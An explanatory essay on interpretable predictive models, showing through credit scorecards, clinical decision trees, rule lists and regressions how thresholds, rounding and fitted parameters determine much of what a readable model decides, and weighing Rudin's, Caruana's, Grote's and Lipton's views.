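# How much of a readable model's behavior lies in its thresholds, constants and fitted parameters

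## The structure and the numbers of a readable model

An interpretable model is a predictive model that a person can understand by reading it. Many are short enough to fit on a card. Doctors have used such models for decades to sort patients by risk, and lenders use them to decide who gets credit. Machine-learning researchers also build them, usually as an alternative to "black boxes" such as large neural networks, whose workings even their makers find hard to follow.

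Nobody has settled exactly what makes a model interpretable. According to a survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), researchers generally agree that rules, point scores, regression models and decision trees are comprehensible when they have few parameters. This criterion depends only on the number of parameters, although two models with the same wording and different parameter values can treat the same person differently.

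The *structure* of a readable model is what remains after someone blanks out its numbers: which inputs appear, in what order, and how the model combines them. A *parameter* is any number that one could change without changing the structure, whether a computer fitted it to data or a person set it by hand. A *threshold* is a parameter that the model compares with some value, so that the outcome switches when the value crosses it.

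Researchers who use machines to find formulas separate structure from numbers in the same way. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Good Equations Get Bad Scores*, replace the numbers in an expression with placeholders and call what remains the equation's structure. By that definition, sin(2x) and sin(3.3x + π) share the structure sin(ax + b). A structure is a family of functions f(x; θ), with one member for each setting of the parameters θ, and the model in use is one member of that family. *Learning Differentiable Programs with Admissible Neural Heuristics* (2020) similarly describes a program as a pair (α, θ), where α is a discrete architecture and θ is a list of real numbers. Different numbers can produce the same behavior, and Wang and colleagues point out that sin(x) and sin(x + 2π) are the same function.

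### The types of model

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict. A much-cited one, by the statistician Leo Breiman and co-authors, identifies heart-attack patients likely to die within 30 days. According to the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree*, the researchers recorded 19 variables for each patient and ended up with three questions, about blood pressure, age and heart rhythm. TIBCO's software manual page *Characteristics of Classification Trees* gives the cutoffs. The tree predicts death for a patient whose lowest systolic pressure in the first 24 hours was above 91, who is older than 62.5, and who has sinus tachycardia (a fast but regular heartbeat).

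A rule list is an ordered series of if-then statements, and the first one that fits decides the case. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues, 2017) gives one that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years. It predicts yes for men aged 18 to 20, then for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offenses, then for anyone with more than three prior offenses, and no for everyone else. The prediction for a man with no prior offenses therefore changes from yes to no when he turns 21. One can rewrite any rule list as a decision tree and any decision tree as a rule list, so choosing between them is partly a matter of layout.

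Logistic regression multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the products and a constant, and turns the sum z into a probability with the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). A hypothetical model of credit default is z = −2 + 3 × utilization − 0.02 × months employed, where utilization is the share of the card limit that the applicant has used. For an applicant with a utilization of 0.8 and ten months in the job, z is 0.2 and the probability of default is about 55 percent. Lipton (2018) reports in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that the American credit-scoring company FICO trained its models by logistic regression and cited interpretability as a reason. FICO first divided quantities such as the debt ratio into bins.

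A generalized additive model still adds its terms together, but each term is a curve instead of a straight line: z = f₁(utilization) + f₂(months employed) + f₃(age). The utilization curve might be flat up to 30 percent and rise steeply after 60. *SeqMaestro* (Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues, 2026) fits several of these model types to genetic sequences, using the curves to see how a prediction varies continuously with one input, and trees to find thresholds and conditions. A person working by hand usually needs a look-up table for the curves.

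In symbolic regression, a machine searches for both the form and the constants of a formula that fits data. Ordinary regression starts from a fixed form and finds only the constants (Aldeia, 2025, *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*). Aldeia, Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Towards symbolic regression for interpretable clinical decision scores*, tested their search program on the standard formula for mean arterial pressure, ⅓ × systolic + ⅔ × diastolic, which is the size one would hope for. It gives about 93 for a blood pressure of 120 over 80.

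A programmatic policy is a short program, written by a search procedure or a language model, that chooses an agent's actions. *DiPRL* (Hu, Zhang and Baier, 2026) includes one for CartPole, a standard task in which software must push a cart left or right to keep a pole upright on it. The program is a single line that pushes the cart left if −0.16 − 0.31 × position − 2.1 × velocity − 6.6 × angle − 2.3 × angular velocity is above zero, and right otherwise. With the cart at rest in the middle and the pole leaning 0.1 radians to the right, the sum is −0.82, so the program pushes the cart right, back under the pole. It earns the maximum score of 500.

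The last model is the scorecard, which gives points for conditions met, adds them, and triggers an action when the total reaches a threshold. It is the simplest of these models and will be the running example.

### A credit scorecard

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026) use the example in *How Simple Can It Get?* to show how a lender might predict credit-card default.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
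| High card utilization | 5 |
| Short employment | 3 |
| Low age | 1 |
| **Flag the applicant at** | **6 or more** |

Take an applicant who has used up most of the card limit, started the current job recently and is not young. The total is 5 + 3 + 0 = 8, and the lender flags the application as risky. Short employment and low age together make only 4, so nobody reaches 6 without high utilization, and anybody with high utilization reaches it by meeting either of the other conditions. (That pattern depends on the 6, and a different threshold can give a different one.)

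The card shows four numbers but contains seven, because "high", "short" and "low" each stand for a threshold. Someone had to decide how much utilization is high and how few months of employment are short. Lumadjeng and colleagues set each threshold at the median of the model's training data, so "low age" means roughly "in the younger half of the borrowers in that data". If the median borrower was 41, a 40-year-old gets the point. If the model had been trained on data from students, the same words would stand for different thresholds.

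Here are all seven types with the numbers taken out.

| Model | What remains | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Lowest systolic pressure above __? Age above __? Sinus tachycardia? | 91; 62.5 |
| Rule list | Yes if male and aged __ to __; else yes if aged __ to __ with __ to __ priors; else yes if priors above __; else no | 18, 20; 21, 23; 2, 3; 3 |
| Logistic regression | σ(__ + __ × utilization + __ × months employed) | −2; 3; −0.02 |
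| Additive model | σ(curve of utilization + curve of months employed + curve of age) | Every number that fixes the shape of a curve |
| Fitted formula | __ × systolic + __ × diastolic | ⅓; ⅔ |
| Programmatic policy | Left if __ + __ × position + __ × velocity + __ × angle + __ × angular velocity is above zero; else right | −0.16; −0.31; −2.1; −6.6; −2.3 |
| Scorecard | Points for high utilization, short employment and low age; flag at __ | 5, 3, 1; 6; three hidden cutoffs |

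Blanking out the numbers removes more information in some rows than in others. *Direction* is whether raising an input raises or lowers the output, and *magnitude* is by how much. The scorecard's words show the direction even without the points, so it is still clear that short employment counts against the applicant. In the logistic regression and the CartPole program, the direction is a plus or minus sign on a coefficient, and it disappears along with the number. Without its numbers, the CartPole program could be one that pushes the cart away from the falling pole. Lumadjeng and colleagues list direction and magnitude as separate ingredients of a model, along with the choice of inputs and the choice between continuous values and yes-or-no conditions. They keep direction in every version and measure how much is lost by simplifying the other three.

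The line between structure and parameter is also blurred at zero. A coefficient of 0.001 is a parameter, but changing it to exactly zero removes its input from the model, which changes the structure. This matters little for a short card, but it means that a procedure that only adjusts numbers can also change the structure.

### Where the numbers come from

Many parameters are fitted to data. To grow a tree, an algorithm tries different inputs and cutoffs and keeps the split that best separates the outcomes. The cutoff of 62.5 in the heart-attack tree probably arose this way, since such algorithms commonly cut halfway between two neighboring values in the data, here 62 and 63. The coefficients of a regression come from minimizing error over the whole dataset. In early symbolic regression, as Aldeia recounts, the programs that generated formulas drew the constants at random, so finding a good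 value was a matter of luck.

Other parameters are policy choices, which depend on how many false alarms someone decides a ward can tolerate, or how many defaults a lender can. The Cardiac Arrest Risk Triage score runs from 0 to 57, and Aldeia and colleagues count a patient as high-risk at 12 or above, a cutoff they take from earlier clinical work. Such choices can also come before fitting. The method of Angelino and colleagues works on yes-or-no features, so someone had divided ages into bands such as 18 to 20 before the search for rules began.

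Rounding also changes a model's weights. The points on the credit scorecard began as exponents in a fitted formula, in which predicted risk is proportional to utilization^1.4 × months employed^−0.9 × age^−0.4. Lumadjeng and colleagues divide the size of each exponent by the largest, multiply by five and round, with a minimum of one point so that every condition stays on the card. Employment goes from 3.2 to 3 and age from 1.4 to 1, which cuts age's weight relative to utilization by 30 percent. The only reason for rounding is that whole numbers are easier to add. Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026), in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, go further and give every condition one point, to spare clinicians the arithmetic at the bedside.

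Some numbers are default settings that nobody changed. Common statistical software sorts cases into "yes" and "no" at a probability of 0.5 unless the user sets another cutoff. The invented applicant above, at 55 percent, would fall on the wrong side of a cutoff that no one at the bank had chosen. The three median cutoffs on the credit card are similar to defaults, since one rule supplies them all, but Lumadjeng and colleagues fixed them deliberately, to isolate what is lost by turning continuous values into yes-or-no conditions.

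A finished model seldom shows where each of its numbers came from. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues have a language model propose conditions, screen these against patient data, and let a program set the final threshold to maximize Youden's J (the share of cases correctly flagged plus the share of non-cases correctly not flagged, minus one). One resulting checklist, for the risk of death in cystic fibrosis, has four conditions and a high-risk threshold of 2 points. Three of the conditions concern FEV₁, the volume of air a patient can blow out in one second. The first is a fall of at least 15 percent from the patient's best value in five years. The other two are a current value of at most 50 percent of the predicted value and one of at most 30 percent. Anyone at or below 30 percent meets both of these limits, and so reaches the threshold on lung function alone. But 30 percent is also a widely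 used clinical cutoff, and a reader can't tell from the checklist whether it came from the patient records or from medical habit by way of the language model.

### What a reader may want from the model

People read models for different purposes, and it is easy to run these together under the word "interpretable".

One purpose is to trace a single decision. Lipton suggests that a rejected applicant may want to know the reason in order to strengthen the next application or contest a mistaken premise. In the credit card example, the trace is 5 + 3 + 0 = 8, against a threshold of 6.

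Another is to predict decisions on new cases. The same applicant may wonder whether paying down the card would be enough, and a branch manager may want to know which of next month's applicants the lender will flag. Both have to work out the decision themselves, because there is no outcome yet to explain.

*Simulatability* is the usual name for how well a person, given the model and an input, can work out the output. In Lipton's strict version, the person must be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation "in reasonable time". What counts as reasonable is subjective, and the effort depends on more than the model's size. For example, a tree may have thousands of branches while the path for any one patient runs through only six. Lipton concludes that no type of model is inherently interpretable, and that a deep enough tree or a long enough rule list may be less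 transparent than a compact neural network.

The remaining purpose is to judge whether the model is acceptable. Regulators, courts, hospital boards and sometimes the public make this judgment, which covers accuracy, fairness, legality and good sense. A model can serve the other two purposes and still be unacceptable. Angelino and colleagues call their rule lists interpretable because the rules "provide a reason for each prediction", but they also warn that the lists are unfit for making policy, since they are not causal models and leave out the costs of right and wrong predictions. Likewise, a clerk could apply the credit scorecard to every application without error and still not know whether it should include age.

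People who call a model readable usually have its structure in mind. Given the structure without the numbers, which of these could a reader do: trace a decision, predict new ones, or judge whether the model is acceptable?

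## The case that readable models can be checked by reading them

People who build readable models give the most confident answer, which is roughly that a reader can do all three if the whole model is on the page. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a prominent defender of this view. In a Quanta Magazine interview, *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, she says that to trust a prediction, "you need to understand how all the computations work". She makes the full case in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), which appeared in a journal in 2019.

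### Rudin's argument

Rudin objected to the common practice of keeping a black box and building a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model agreed with the black box in every case, an organization could use the simpler model and discard the black box. So anyone who still needs the black box has an explanation that is wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 percent of the time misdescribes one decision in ten, and the person relying on it can't tell which.

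This kind of agreement is usually called *fidelity*, and even an explanation with high fidelity can give the wrong reason. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal record but not race. Since both inputs correlate with race in the data, a second model could match the predictions quite well with a rule that cites race. A defendant would then hear "you are high-risk because you are black" even though the original model never received race as an input. Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS, with race among its inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal record.

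Rudin says that black boxes are often not much more accurate than readable models on structured data with meaningful features, which means tables whose columns stand for something, such as age or number of arrests. If they were far more accurate, being able to check a model by reading it would count for little. Her main example is a rule list by Angelino and colleagues that predicts reoffending. It uses only three inputs, whereas COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, and the two have similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. She also cites a 2018 credit-scoring competition in which FICO told entrants to build a black box that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted an additive model instead and won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the interpretable models and the black boxes.

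Rudin offers a conjecture about why simple models do so well. A finite dataset can't single out one best model, so many different models may fit it almost equally well. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model, although finding it may take a lot of computation.

The rest of the argument is that people can find and argue about the errors in a model they can see. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. They would see the omission if they had the printed model. Typing errors are also more likely on long questionnaires. If clerks mistype 1 percent of entries, about 73 percent of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake (1 − 0.99^130), compared with 3 percent of forms with three entries.

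A readable model also lets critics dispute exact figures. One scorecard in Rudin's paper predicts arrest within three years of release. It adds a point for people aged 18 to 24 at release and subtracts one for people aged 40 or over. If no other condition applies, the predicted risk is 50 percent for a 20-year-old, 26.9 percent for a 30-year-old and 11.9 percent for a 45-year-old. A defense lawyer who thinks the scorecard gives age too much weight can object to those specific point values.

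Rudin had seen this work in practice. Early in her career she helped New York's power company, Con Edison, predict which manholes would catch fire or explode. One of the models used the number of neutral cables. The company's staff looked at the model and told her that neutral cables should not be in it, and the database turned out to have a flaw.

Rudin also qualifies her argument more than her title suggests. She thinks that interpretability means different things in different fields and that no single definition is enough. Readable models take expertise and hard computation to build, and she doubts that the effort is worthwhile in low-stakes uses such as advertising. She grants, as Angelino and colleagues do, that models of reoffending are not causal, and that a small change in the training data can produce a completely different decision tree. She counts this instability as an advantage,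 because an expert can pick the tree that makes most sense. But it also means that the chosen tree is one of several that the data would have supported, perhaps with other questions and cutoffs.

### The asthma rule

The best evidence for this view comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s, researchers at several American institutions tested whether machine learning could predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. As part of this work, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995), in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, tried to learn rules for identifying patients who could safely stay out of hospital.

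Neural networks were the most accurate method. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived, so random guessing scores 0.5.) The team decided not to use the neural networks, and Rich Caruana of Microsoft Research, who had worked on them, explains why in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017).

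The rule-learning program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. By Caruana's account, the researchers were the first to question it, though many retellings credit a doctor. "You don't need a background in medicine to question this rule," he writes. The researchers raised it with the doctors at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals admit them at once, sometimes straight to intensive care. This early treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home might have withdrawn the care that lowered these patients' risk.

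The neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The team knew several ways to repair that, but they could not find out what else might need repair. They used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the pattern, but as a negative weight on asthma that anyone could see and change.

Two decades later Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, went back to data on 14,199 of the patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They fitted an additive model with a term for each of 46 inputs and ten more for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.843 of logistic regression and the 0.846 of random forests, a black-box method that combines many trees. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. Because the model adds its terms together, an expert can set the asthma term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma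 raises the risk, without changing the other terms.

In the additive model, the asthma fault was in the fitted height of a graph, and in the regression it was in the sign of a coefficient. With its numbers blanked out, the additive model shows only that asthma is an input, which any doctor would want. The rule from the 1990s, however, gave the direction in words, as a scorecard does. The case for checking models by reading them is therefore strongest when reading includes the numbers. But people could spot the neutral cables fault from the name of an input alone.

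Reading the regression's asthma weight showed that it was wrong, but not what it should be. Caruana and colleagues say that one could make it zero or positive. The terms are on a log-odds scale, where adding 1 multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. For a patient whose other terms put the risk at 10 percent, an asthma term of 0 leaves the risk there, while a term of 1 raises it to 23 percent. Setting the term to zero stops the model from treating asthma as protective, but it also assigns no added risk to a group that the doctors considered to be in serious danger. Better data would settle the matter, but collecting it would mean withholding care from people with asthma.

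No one could work out from the printed model alone whether the negative asthma term is wrong, because that depends on how the model is used. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting costs should keep it, since asthma patients will go on getting good care and surviving.

### What a list of inputs rules out

Readable models were in official use long before anyone called them interpretable. Rudin mentions a parole score from 1928 that gave people points for being a "ne'er do well". She suggests banning black boxes by law from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

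Veskoukis and Kalles (2025) make this claim in *Governance by Evidence*, a study of privacy law and decision trees in fields such as healthcare, banking and public administration. They write that every path through a tree is a rule that a person can read, and that this transparency "supports audit and documentation". But their audit covers only the names of the inputs. They narrowed 19,405 publication records to 596 papers whose abstracts named inputs to a decision tree, with 1,749 inputs in all. They used a language model, with human checks on a sample, to help sort the inputs into categories such as health, financial and children's data, and matched these to thirteen European and American legal frameworks. Healthcare accounted for more than half of the regulated inputs. They did not look at thresholds, and did not need to, because whether a law covers a kind of data doesn't depend on the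 threshold a tree applies to it.

If a model's list of inputs is complete, two people who match on every listed input must get the same output, however much they differ in other ways. The credit scorecard uses card utilization, length of employment and age. From that list alone, an auditor can tell that the scorecard doesn't treat two otherwise identical applicants differently because of their religion. The auditor can also see that the model uses age, and ask whether the lender is allowed to use it.

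But the list of inputs does not rule out indirect effects, because age and criminal record can partly stand in for race. Caruana warns against deleting inputs such as asthma or race as a remedy. Deleting an input changes the terms for other inputs that correlate with it, so the pattern may survive in terms that nobody will think to check. He would keep the input, read its term and correct it. By this reasoning, a model that leaves out race can be worse than one that includes it.

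The list doesn't show that an input matters, either. Suppose the lender raised the threshold on the credit card from 6 points to 7. High utilization and low age would then fall short at 6, and high utilization and short employment would pass at 8 with or without the age point. Age would never change a decision, but it would still be on the list. Published lists can also be incomplete. Veskoukis and Kalles worked from abstracts, so they missed any input that appeared only in the body of a paper or not at all.

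### Faults that nobody expects

The asthma rule was easy to catch because everyone at the meeting already believed that asthma is dangerous. In the slides for his talk *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* (2017), Caruana raised the harder problem of what other "bad patterns" the rule-learning program had missed.

At least two other conditions, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, also lower the predicted risk in the additive model. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care. The 1990s project had not recognized either pattern. Caruana's explanation for chest pain is that the program never produced a rule about it. That is fair, but the project had also fitted a logistic regression, which presumably had a weight for chest pain. If that weight was negative too, no one seems to have mentioned it.

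Readers can notice some faults as odd shapes in a graph, even without medical knowledge. The graph for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute. Caruana and colleagues investigated and found no patients in that range. The data recorded a heart rate of zero for 91 percent of patients, apparently because the people who compiled it had entered zero whenever the rate was normal or unmeasured.

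Other oddities are easy to see but hard to judge, such as the jumps in risk at ages 67 and 86. The first might have to do with retirement and changes in health insurance. The second might mean that doctors treat the very old differently, or it might be an accident of the fitting. Caruana and colleagues can't tell which from reading the model, and suggest training it again on other samples to see whether the jump persists.

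Readers are least likely to notice a number that has the right sign but the wrong size. If intensive care had been a little less effective in the 1990s, asthma patients would have died slightly more often than other pneumonia patients. The asthma weight would then have been slightly positive, and no one at the project meeting would have objected. Yet the model would still have badly underestimated the danger of sending these patients home, for the same reason. People noticed the fault only because the treatment worked well enough to make the weight negative.

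Long models are harder to check by reading. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model of hospital readmission, with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. They say that experts cannot carefully examine every term in a model of that size, and they did not try to. They picked three patients and discussed the six terms that added most to each one's risk, which is a good way to explain three predictions but not to find a bad term among thousands.

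### Grote's criticism

Thomas Grote, a philosopher at the University of Tübingen, considers the question for medicine in *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023). He distinguishes a strong version of the idea, which relies on simple models such as regressions and decision trees, from a moderate one, which builds readable parts into a neural network. He prefers interpretable models to the alternatives, but doubts that the strong version is feasible in clinical medicine.

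One of Grote's reasons is accuracy. Deep learning produced the breakthroughs in diagnosis from medical images, and he thinks a regression or a decision tree is unlikely to match a deep learning model that performs astonishingly well. He also says Rudin's claim that there is no trade-off is empirical, not principled, so a new kind of network could refute it for any given task.

Grote also points out that medical knowledge is incomplete. For many diseases nobody knows a reliable biological marker, and it can be hard to tell whether a link between two variables is causal or spurious. This matters for the asthma case, which depended on doctors who knew what asthma does. Like Lipton, Grote notes that a tree can be too large to understand, and he cites experiments in which people given too much information overlooked glitches even in quite simple models.

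Rudin has a good reply on accuracy, which is that she made her claim about tables with meaningful columns and did not propose decision trees for reading mammograms. Her suggested ban would also allow a black box wherever no interpretable model can match it. For images, she favors neural networks that compare parts of a new image with stored examples, and she counts these as interpretable. Grote examines one of them, a mammography model that Rudin helped to develop. Its AUC was about 0.07 below the radiologists' 0.91, and he notes that nobody had shown how an unconstrained network would compare.

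She could also answer that gaps in medical knowledge don't justify hiding the model. A doctor who can't tell whether a weight is spurious by looking at it won't do any better if the weight is hidden. That seems right, and it is probably the strongest argument for her position, since she only has to show that reading the model is better than not reading it.

With the image networks, however, a radiologist can see which stored example the network matched to a lesion and the similarity score for the two, but cannot follow the many layers of arithmetic that produced the score. That falls well short of understanding "all the computations". Rudin's argument shows that a reader of a simple model could find the glitches that people overlook, but experiments are needed to show whether readers actually do.

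## The case that the numbers decide much of what a readable model does

Rudin's argument assumes that some types of model, such as short rule lists and scorecards, are readable and others are not. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton rejects this division in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, partly because a model of any type can grow too large to follow. He also has a reason that applies to short models, which concerns what each number means.

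People often read a coefficient in a linear model as the strength of the link between an input and the outcome. Lipton calls a model decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation, but he warns that such explanations are fragile. In his example, the coefficient on vaccination in a model of flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weakened immunity.

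In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 older people and 200 of 1,000 younger people have had the flu vaccine. Among the older people, 10 percent of the vaccinated and 20 percent of the unvaccinated catch flu. Among the younger people, the figures are 2 and 4 percent. The vaccine halves the risk in both groups, yet 84 of the 1,000 vaccinated people catch flu, against 72 of the 1,000 unvaccinated, because most of the vaccinated are older. A logistic regression with vaccination as its only input gives it a coefficient of about +0.17. Adding age to the model changes that coefficient to about −0.8.

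So a coefficient can mislead even when the model has only one input. But Lipton does not argue that changing a number slightly can change what a model does. Whether it does depends on how each type of model uses its numbers, and the scorecard is the easiest to start with.

### Seven rules on one card

The credit scorecard gives 5 points for high utilization, 3 for short employment and 1 for low age, and the lender flags anyone who reaches 6. The three yes-or-no conditions make eight kinds of applicant, and with these points each kind has a different total: 0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9. The table shows what happens if the lender changes only the flagging threshold.

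| Flag at | Whom the lender flags | Kinds of applicant flagged, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone who meets any condition | 7 |
| 2 or 3 | High utilization or short employment | 6 |
| 4 | High utilization, or short employment together with low age | 5 |
| 5 | High utilization | 4 |
| 6 | High utilization together with either other condition | 3 |
| 7 or 8 | High utilization together with short employment | 2 |
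| 9 | Only people who meet all three conditions | 1 |

At a threshold of 5, two of the three printed conditions, employment and age, never affect a decision, because high utilization reaches the threshold alone and the other two add up to only 4. At a threshold of 3 or 8, age has no effect. Raising the threshold from 3 to 8 changes the link between utilization and employment from "or" to "and", which looks like a change of structure even though the lender has changed only one digit.

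The number of people this affects depends on how many applicants there are of each kind. Since the card's cutoffs are medians, about half of the training applicants meet each condition. If the conditions were independent, each kind would make up an eighth of the applicants, and raising the threshold from 5 to 6 would clear one applicant in eight. The real share would differ, since young people have had less time to build up a long employment history.

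The points matter as well. Lumadjeng and colleagues compare the scorecard with what they call a tally, in which each condition counts for one point and the lender flags anyone with two. The tally flags an applicant with short employment and low age, who has only 4 points on the scorecard. No threshold on the scorecard reproduces the tally, because the lender would have to flag at 4 or lower to include that applicant, and would then also flag everyone with high utilization, even those who meet no other condition. If the lender can change both the points and the threshold, these three conditions can produce 18 different rules, not counting the ones that flag everybody or nobody.

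A condition worth few points can still decide the verdict. Lumadjeng and colleagues made another scorecard, for online fraud, from a public dataset of about 151,000 cases. It gives 5 points if many accounts share the customer's internet address, 2 if many share the device, 1 if the dataset codes the customer's sex as 1, and 1 if the purchase is small. It flags customers who score at least 8 of the 9 possible points, which requires both the shared address and the shared device, plus at least one of the one-point conditions. Two customers who meet both sharing conditions and make large purchases can therefore get different verdicts because of their sex.

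Sex hardly matters in the formula behind this card, where its exponent is 0.01, compared with 0.56 for the shared address. Lumadjeng and colleagues scale every input to run from 0.01 to 10.01, so sex can change the formula's score by about 7 percent, while the address can change it by a factor of nearly 50. Sex has a point on the card only because of the one-point minimum. That point can be decisive because the best threshold on their validation data was 8, so it would be wrong to conclude from "1 out of 9" that sex is a minor factor on the card.

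### Where a tree cuts

Suppose a lender's decision tree splits applicants by income, and the closest training incomes on either side of the split are 40,000 and 60,000. As Berzal, Cubero and colleagues point out in *Building multi-way decision trees with numerical attributes*, every cut between these two values sorts the training data the same way. The software therefore needs a convention for choosing the cut, and that convention determines which side of the split a new applicant earning 48,000 falls on.

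Most algorithms set the cut at the midpoint, which here is 50,000, so the applicant falls into the lower group. C4.5, a well-known tree-growing program, uses the largest value in the training data that does not exceed the midpoint. If that value is 40,000, the applicant falls into the higher group. C4.5 searches the whole training set for that value, including people whom earlier questions sent down other branches. If one of them earns 49,500, the cut moves to 49,500 and the applicant is back in the lower group.

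Berzal and colleagues propose a different convention, in which the cut depends on the number of training cases on each side of the gap. With L cases below and R above, the cut is (R × 40,000 + L × 60,000) / (L + R). Ten cases below and 90 above give a cut of 42,000, and the reverse gives 58,000. They expect no gain in accuracy and recommend the convention because they find the resulting trees "more appealing".

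Even when a true cutoff exists, the midpoint can miss it systematically. *Analyzing decision tree bias towards the minority class* (2025) compares the threshold a tree learns with the true one and finds that the bias can favor either the larger or the smaller class, depending on how the data arise. One cause is uneven class sizes. For example, the outcome might really change at an income of 50,000, while the training data contain 99 incomes scattered evenly below it and four scattered evenly between it and 100,000. On average, the nearest income below the cutoff is 500 away and the nearest above is 10,000 away, so the midpoint averages 54,750 and the tree will tend to misclassify people who earn a little over 50,000.

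These effects shrink as the data grow. With 10,000 applicants, the incomes on either side of a cut may be only a few dollars apart, and the choice of convention affects almost nobody. But each question in a tree divides the data again. A tree that starts with 1,000 applicants and halves them four times has about 60 left for each of the next questions, so the gaps widen toward the bottom of the tree, where it classifies applicants.

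Rounding a threshold can also move people across it. The heart-attack tree splits patients by whether they are older than 62.5. If the hospital records age in whole years, rounding the threshold down to 62 leaves every patient in the same group, but rounding it up to 63 moves every 63-year-old into the younger group.

The search for thresholds also affects which questions appear in the tree. An input with many distinct values offers many possible cuts, and the best of them will look good partly by luck. Quinlan's *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* found that this gave numeric inputs an unfair advantage in the program. The remedy was to subtract the information needed to state the threshold from each numeric split's information gain. Stating the threshold takes log₂(N − 1) bits when the input has N distinct values. For 50 applicants with 50 different incomes, the deduction is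 about 5.6 bits, or 0.11 bits per applicant, which is substantial because a split on a yes-or-no outcome can gain at most 1 bit per applicant.

Quinlan compared the old and new versions on twenty datasets. The new trees were 12 percent smaller on average and made 4 percent fewer errors. On a diabetes dataset, the average size fell from 128 to 44 and the error rate from 28.3 to 25.4 percent. Quinlan then added twenty random inputs to every dataset, ten of them numeric. The old version's errors rose by 12 percent on average, while the new version's rose much less. The old version was more likely to use a random numeric input in the tree, because the input offered so many possible cuts that one of them seemed to work. A person who sees income in such a tree can't tell whether income matters or was chosen only because it offered many places to cut.

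### Rules with the same wording

Some methods build a model from many short rules and add up the weights of those that fit a case. Each rule is easy to read, but several may use the same inputs with slightly different thresholds. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*, refitted three of these methods (RuleFit, FIGS and SIRUS) to five datasets and looked for overlapping rules.

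RuleFit produced this pair from a dataset of crab measurements. A rule applies when all three inputs are at or below its limits.

| Index number | Frontal lobe size | Body depth | Weight | Training cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.5 | 17.3 | 11.45 | −1.23 | 38 |
| 26.0 | 17.75 | 11.3 | +0.17 | 38 |

The two rules differ only in their thresholds and weights, but one lowers the score and the other raises it. Both apply to the same 36 training cases, where their net effect is −1.06, and each also covers two crabs that the other does not. Someone who reads only the rule with the positive weight would conclude that small crabs of this kind get a higher score, which is true for two of the 38 cases it covers.

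In a SIRUS model of patients recovering from surgery, both rules use a code for how stable the patient's blood pressure is. A code below 1 lowers the output by 0.091, and a code below 2 raises it by 0.048. A patient with code 0 meets both conditions, for a net effect of −0.043. A patient with code 1 meets only the second, for +0.048, and a patient with code 2 meets neither. SIRUS averages its rules, so the effects on the final prediction are smaller. As the code rises, the combined effect rises and then falls, which neither rule shows alone.

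Krishnamoorthy says that these overlaps are not mathematical errors but that they make more work for a reader. With RuleFit, the average number of rules that applied to a new case ranged from about 7 to 19 across the five datasets, and 35 rules applied to one case. Krishnamoorthy is also promoting a rival method, which lets each input appear in only one tree, and so has a motive to pick bad examples, but the overlaps are real. Avoiding them with the strictest form of the rival method lowers AUC by 1.8 points on average.

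### The same coefficient for different people

Logistic regression has no internal threshold, but its S-shaped function makes the effect of one number depend on all the others. In *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024) give an example with a coefficient of about 1.61, the natural logarithm of 5. Raising the input by one unit multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by 5, where the odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

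For a person whose risk is 0.10, the odds are 0.10/0.90, or about 0.111. Multiplying the odds by five gives 0.556, which converts back to a risk of 0.556/1.556, or 0.357. For someone who starts at 0.25, the same steps give 0.625. If the organization calls anyone at 0.5 or above high-risk, the same change in the same input reclassifies only the second person. The change makes little difference at the extremes, where a risk of 0.01 becomes 0.048 and a risk of 0.90 becomes 0.978. A coefficient of this size can add at most 0.38 to a person's risk, raising it from 0.31 to 0.69.

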